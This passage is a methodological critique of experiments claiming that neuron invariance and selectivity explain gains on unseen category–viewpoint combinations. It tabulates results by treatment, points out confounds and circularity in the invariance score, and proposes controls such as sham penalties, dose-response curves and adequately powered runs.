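To explain the gains, Sakai and colleagues gave each neuron a score of √(S · I). S is a version of class selectivity, and I is 1 minus the difference between the neuron's highest and lowest average activity for its preferred category across viewing conditions. For example, if a neuron prefers cars, has an S of 0.6, and its average activity for cars ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, then its I is 0.7 and its score is about 0.65. Across all experiments, the score of the top neurons had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on missing combinations.

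The table counts results over the 12 pairings of dataset and variety.

| Treatment | Accuracy rose | Score rose | Accuracy rose when score rose | Accuracy rose when score did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned batch normalisation | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance penalty | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

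If invariance mediated the gains, accuracy should rise mainly when the invariance score does. Accuracy rose in 88% of the cases where the score rose and in 60% of the cases where it didn't. Even if all 36 cases were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Longer training improved accuracy almost as often when the score didn't rise as when it did, so it probably works at least partly through something other than invariance, as Sakai and colleagues accept.

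The correlation of 0.89 is also weaker evidence than it looks. More varied training data raises both the score and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. And the score covers every viewing condition, including the combinations missing from training. A neuron that responds to a car from an unseen angle will raise the score and help the head recognise the car, so the score partly measures the generalisation it is meant to explain.

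The invariance penalty can also fall without the neurons becoming more invariant. Dividing every activation by 10 and multiplying the head's weights by 10 would reduce it tenfold without changing any prediction. Leavitt and Morcos's result also casts doubt on the selectivity half of the score, since lower selectivity improved accuracy in one of their networks.

Sakai and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on missing combinations in a separate trial, so treatments with more settings to try had more chances to benefit. The search covered 5 options for the baseline and 100 for the invariance penalty. All three treatments together did worse than the baseline in 7 of 12 cases.

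### Controls for a convincing experiment

Comparing a network trained with a parallelism penalty to one trained without it would not be enough to show whether parallel factor directions improve accuracy on new combinations.

Researchers should compare networks with about the same in-distribution accuracy, because a network that has learned its task better usually does better on shifted data too. In one comparison by Hazratian and Zia, a network with plain training scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on heavily corrupted copies, while a probe scored 79.5% and 41.8%. Any difference in geometry between these two would appear to predict robustness, even if the geometry had no effect. The networks should be matched before anyone looks at the shifted results.

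One control is a **sham penalty** that has the same form as the real one but encourages an irrelevant geometry, for example by shuffling the factor labels. The GeoStruct experiment lacked this control. The sham's gradients in the encoder should be about as large as those of the real penalty, which using the same λ doesn't guarantee. Removing a penalty, as Harun and colleagues did with their entropy loss, also removes its side effects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of geometry.

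Another control is a **dose-response curve**. Different penalty strengths should produce different degrees of parallelism, and accuracy should vary with the degree achieved. Accuracy may peak at an intermediate value, as it did for class selectivity. This can't replace the sham control, because the noise experiment had a clear dose-response curve and was still confounded.

If parallelism caused the gain, removing it should remove the gain. To test this, a researcher could continue training with the parallelism penalty reversed while holding in-distribution accuracy steady. Applying an inverse matrix to the representations and adjusting the head to match would not test it, because every prediction would stay the same. For properties that an invertible map can change, such as the covariance spectrum, it is cleaner to restore the original property with such a map and train a new head under the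 same weight penalty. This preserves the information in the representations, so any loss of accuracy must come from the geometry's effect on the head.

The researcher should choose the penalty's strength on one set of missing combinations, fix every setting, and then report accuracy on other missing combinations, including some that involve different factors. Otherwise the choice of settings alone can produce a gain, as it can in DomainBed. The experiment would also need about 160 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain at the 5% significance level, if the standard deviation between runs were 6.4 points, as it was on Camelyon17.
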